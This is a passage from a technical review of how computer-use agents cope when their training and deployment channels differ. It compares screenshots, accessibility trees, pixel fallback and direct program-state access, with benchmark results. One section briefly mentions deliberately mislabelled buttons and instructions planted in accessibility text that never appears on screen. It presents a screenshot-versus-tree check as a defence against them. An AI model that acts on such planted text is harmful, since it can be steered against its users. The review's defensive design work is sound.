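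Robotics has a version of this called *modality dropout*. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) trains a robot to handle its camera cutting out. At each training step, the program picks one kind of input and blanks it entirely in a randomly chosen share of the examples. The share starts at zero, rises partway through training and returns to zero by the end, so the robot finishes on complete input. The program also measures how much the policy relies on each input and rewards the policy for relying on them more evenly.

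The same procedure could work for a computer-use agent, but the robot result isn't evidence that it does. The procedure can also create the imitation gap if the program hides the tree in a step where the teacher used the payment number. Those steps should keep their tree or have "ask the user" as the correct action.

Evidence on training with varied harnesses comes mainly from coding agents. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that learn one harness's conventions, such as the order in which it lists past steps, along with the task, and do worse when that order changes. It argues that training on many harnesses helps only if they differ in ways that matter after training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training, for the same reason, on many small harnesses assembled from interchangeable instructions, tools and ways of managing memory.

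In a controlled experiment, *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) found modest gains on the harnesses used in training and no significant gain on one held back for testing. Wang and colleagues' training on altered web pages had also failed to make screenshot agents less sensitive to zoom. Training on varied channels may therefore prepare an agent for those channels, but an unfamiliar one still needs its own test. Each added channel also requires at least one more copy of the observations, plus the computing time to train on it.

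### Practising in the deployment harness

If the developer knows which harness the agent will be deployed in, they can train the agent in it. But a full harness is hard to connect to the software that trains models, so researchers often train in a simplified copy instead, which introduces another mismatch.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on its own runs in a harness with extra tools, then tested it on chemistry problems in a plainer harness. The model solved 12% of the problems both before and after training. After training, it kept calling tools that the plainer harness lacked until it ran out of turns. A policy that has learned element-ID actions would make a similar mistake if it sent `click [17]` to a harness that accepts only coordinates.

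*OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets a model practise in an unsimplified harness. The harness runs as usual, but its requests go through a *proxy*, a program that passes them to the model in training and records each request and reply. Every attempt runs on a separate remote machine. When the attempt ends, a check scores it, and each recorded reply gets that score as its reward. The researchers discard attempts that end in a network fault or a crash, because scoring them would penalise correct actions.

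An 8-billion-parameter agent for graphical interfaces needed little training data. It imitated 795 demonstrations and then practised on 252 tasks for desktops, and used 1,496 demonstrations and 900 tasks for browsers. It completed 37.7% of OSWorld-Verified, 63.0% of Online-Mind2Web and 72.3% of WebVoyager, which is good for an open model of its size. But without an otherwise identical agent trained in a simplified harness, nobody can tell how much of this performance came from matching the deployment channel.

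For text-based agents that use tools, Yu and colleagues separate the effect of imitation from that of practice through reinforcement learning. Practice raised the share of ClawEval tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts from 21.7% to 31.7%, but on QwenClawBench the gain was only from 32.1% to 33.7%. Both stages used the real harnesses, so these gains came from reinforcement learning, not from removing a mismatch. Mu and colleagues' exercises are still clearer evidence that further training in a new harness can turn a performance loss into a gain.

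This remedy requires access to the model's weights, a copy of the software that resets after each attempt, and an automatic check of success. Attempts that use screenshots also take much more computing time than those that use text. The more closely a policy fits one harness, the more an update to that harness can reduce its performance, as the reversed fields did.

### Sending both channels at run time

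Some remedies don't change the model. The simplest is to send it a screenshot and a tree together, so that each can provide information the other lacks. For example, the screenshot shows which unlabelled button has a tick on it, and the tree gives that button's exact position.

Cua Driver, a layer of software between an agent's harness and the desktop, returns a window's accessibility tree and screenshot in one call, according to Cua's documentation. This should make the page less likely to change between the two captures. The tree lists what the agent can act on, and the screenshot helps it pick the right item and see anything the tree omits or gets wrong. If neither the tree nor the browser's own data includes the target, an optional parser can divide the same screenshot into labelled regions.

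The benefit of adding a tree depends on the model. In the earlier comparisons, the largest gains went to models that had trained with both screenshots and trees or were weak at finding controls, while Korgul and colleagues found no significant gain in their small test. Adding a tree creates a new mismatch for a model trained only on plain screenshots.

The tree also takes time to produce. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) measured this with Agent S2. Tasks in programs with many elements, such as the LibreOffice suite, became much slower, and the tree could add thousands of tokens to every request. In programs with fewer elements, such as the image editor GIMP, the tree could make the whole task quicker. Drawing set-of-marks boxes added no significant delay of its own.

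Shen and colleagues chose screenshots for their main tests because every platform can supply them, while trees may be incomplete or absent. A developer who relies on both therefore has to decide what the agent should do when one is missing.

### Falling back to pixels

With Cua Driver, an agent first tries to act on an element through the operating system's accessibility functions. If that fails, it clicks a point taken from the same screenshot. Both methods can leave the window in the background, so a person can keep using the computer. As a last resort, the driver brings the window to the front, which games and canvas programs such as Blender need.

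After each action, the driver reports whether it could confirm the effect by rereading the accessibility data. It can do this only for the element route. Some programs report a change that they never made, so the driver marks those results as unverifiable and recommends the next route. The agent then has to take a fresh observation to check the effect itself. If an element reference has expired, the driver rejects the action and recommends a new snapshot, so the agent doesn't abandon the accessibility tree just because the page has changed.

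The limits depend on the operating system. On macOS, some windows lose their accessibility tree when they are on another virtual desktop. On Linux systems that use the Wayland display software, the driver does not send raw keystrokes to a background window, because they might go to the wrong program.

Falling back to coordinates helps only if the agent can click accurately with them. An agent that names elements on 95 screens out of 100 gets little practice with coordinates, and the other five screens are likely to be difficult. A developer should test those screens separately by switching off the element tree and measuring how often the agent clicks the right target.

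How the model chooses its actions also affects whether it recovers from a missed click. Gupta and colleagues found that MolmoWeb could get stuck clicking the same spot when it always took its most probable action. Letting it choose at random among likely actions raised its WebVoyager score from 61.4% to 68.5%. This change requires no retraining, but random choices are less suitable for actions such as releasing a payment.

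### Checking one channel against the other

A harness with both channels can also check whether they agree. Before the agent clicks element 17, a program could read the text in that part of the screenshot and compare it with the element's name in the tree. If the name in the tree is "Approve" but the text in the screenshot is "Reject", the harness stops and asks the user. A check like this would have caught the deliberately mislabelled Save and Cancel buttons in the MERJ experiment. It could also flag text that appears in the tree but nowhere on the screen, which is one place where attackers hide instructions.

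*Tactile* (2026), a system that combines accessibility data with text recognition and a visual fallback, lists stronger checks of this kind as future work. It found that some actions listed in accessibility data don't reliably have any effect. Its visual methods can fail too, and the agent may then be unable to tell whether an action worked.

The main drawback of the check is false alarms. Suppose 1% of controls have misleading names, and the check catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the correct ones. In 1,000 clicks, it would stop the agent about 10 times for a misleading name and 50 times for a correct one. Many harmless differences could trigger a false alarm, such as an icon with no text or a label that adds detail for people who use screen readers. It may make sense to run the check only before actions that are hard to undo.

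### Working on program state instead of the screen

The agent may not need to look at the software at all. A spreadsheet, for example, is a file that a program can read directly. This avoids the grounding problem and reveals things that the screen doesn't. A cell that shows 1,240 could contain that number or a formula that adds five others, and a screenshot may look the same in both cases.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness built around this idea. Its main agent has a command line, a file editor and Python, but no mouse. The agent looks for where a program stores its data and changes the data there. For web pages, it calls on a specialist that reads the DOM. If no such route exists, it passes that part of the task to another specialist that works from screenshots. It did this in 28 of 108 tasks, and in only 1.1% of its steps.

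When the agent says it has finished, a separate *finish gate* inspects the saved result. The gate gets the user's instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's account of what it did. If the gate finds something missing, it sends the agent back to fix it, up to three times.

These are results for Claude Opus 4.8 on *OSWorld 2.0*, in percent:

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Partial score |
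|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| Command line only, without specialists or gate | 15.7 | 45.9 |
| StateAct | 26.9 | 61.6 |
| StateAct without the finish gate | 23.1 | 57.5 |
| StateAct with the main agent operating the screen itself | 18.5 | 51.3 |
| StateAct with a much weaker screenshot specialist | 18.5 | 43.2 |

The gain over screenshots is about seven tasks out of 108, which could be chance. The drop in cost from about $72 to $7.80 a task is harder to attribute to chance. The last row shows that a rarely used fallback can matter a lot, since replacing the screenshot specialist lowered the partial score by 18 points. On four easier benchmarks, the same replacement changed the score by about 2 points or less.

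The advantage also depends on the task. On OSWorld-Verified, whose tasks are shorter, StateAct completed 78.4% of tasks and the ordinary harness completed 77.3%. On the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, the partial score rose from 69.0% to 81.9%. Yang and colleagues expect no benefit for work such as image editing or page layout, where the appearance on the screen is the result.

Reading the state doesn't ensure that the agent understands it. Of 76 imperfect results that reached the finish gate, the gate passed 68. It could detect a missing file or an unsaved change, but if the agent had misread an instruction, the gate usually made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues attribute 38 of the 79 imperfect results to reasoning errors.

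*ASIL* (Xie and Chen, 2026) goes further and gives the agent a purpose-built interface for each program. The interface describes the program's state in JSON and offers actions such as "set this value" or "rename this layer". An adapter carries out each action by editing a file, running a script or calling the program's own service. Xie and Chen built adapters for 15 applications and wrote 380 tasks.

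GPT-5.4 completed 81.6% of the tasks through ASIL with 15 steps, but only 6.6% from screenshots with 50 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.2% through ASIL and 26.6% from screenshots. The 81.2% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks, so it probably includes partial credit. With partial credit, Claude's screenshot score is 30.3%.

Part of this gap comes from the set-up. In the main test, only the ASIL agents got hints about what the checker would look for. On 30 tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 29 with the hints and 26 without, so the hints can't explain most of the 75-point gap. The very low screenshot score is more doubtful, because GPT-5.4 did well from screenshots on Guan and colleagues' short tasks. This suggests that long tasks or an unhelpful screenshot harness account for some of its failures here.

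The form of the structure also mattered. On 60 LibreOffice tasks without hints, ASIL beat LibreOffice's own programming interface by 28 to 38 points, depending on the model, although that interface can do everything ASIL does. On diagram tasks, ASIL only matched draw.io's existing agent interface when the model was GPT-5.4, and did worse when it was Sonnet.

ASIL's simple format is also easy to learn. Imitation raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 66.6% to 80.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 82.2%. These gains are in the JSON channel, and there is no reason to expect them on screenshots. Training an agent this way therefore creates a new version of the original mismatch, which appears when the agent has to use a program without an adapter.

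GPT-5.4 still did poorly at photo editing, averaging 14.7% on 24 hard tasks in GIMP and fully completing none. On a different set of 44 GIMP tasks, adding screenshots to the JSON barely changed the score (43.7%, compared with 44.1% without them). Xie and Chen suspect that a lack of suitable actions limited the agent more than the missing screenshots did.

Both systems need access that many deployments don't have. ASIL requires a program to have a readable file format, a scripting language or a service interface, and some closed programs have none of these. On a remote desktop, the agent would have to run its code on the remote machine. Writing an adapter also takes skilled work. GPT-5.4 turned a prepared description of one program's interface into a small working adapter in 25 seconds, but people still had to find the interface and review the result.

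Direct access carries risks that clicking doesn't. If the payroll agent changes Lindgren's payment in the database, it may skip the confirmation box and the log entry that the Approve button would have triggered. An open window can also show outdated data until the program reloads. Xie and Chen recommend permission limits, logs and a confirmation step before destructive actions.

### Matching the remedy to the mismatch

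| Kind of mismatch | Remedies to try | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The same content arrives in a new order or layout | Restore the old format in the harness, or train further in the new one | Large effects for a very small model on simple tasks |
| The agent names elements, but deployment needs coordinates | Convert tree demonstrations into screenshot data, or add a screen parser | Capable small web agents, but no clean measure of how much conversion closes the gap |
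| The parser misses or misreads elements | Retrain the parser on the target software, in the policy's own format | A large gain on one simulated phone; little sign of transfer to other apps |
| The agent relies on having two inputs and gets one | Hide each input at random during training | Use in robotics; no measured gain for computer use |
| Training used a simplified harness or extra tools | Practise in the deployment harness | Good scores, without a matched comparison |
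| A screenshot agent ignores a useful tree | Train further with both inputs | Large gains in one study of business software, for a model that already read trees |
| The tree lacks names or controls | Send a screenshot too, and fall back to coordinates | Mixed: large gains for some models, none for others |
| The tree is wrong or contains planted text | Compare it with the screenshot before risky actions | A reasonable design without a measured success rate |
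| The screen doesn't show a fact the task needs | Supply the tree or the program's state, or teach the agent to look or ask | State access cut costs sharply and may have raised success; training on screenshots alone can't help |
| Deployment offers only a remote picture | Convert demonstrations, add a parser, or install software on the remote machine | Indirect, from agents that work on local screenshots |
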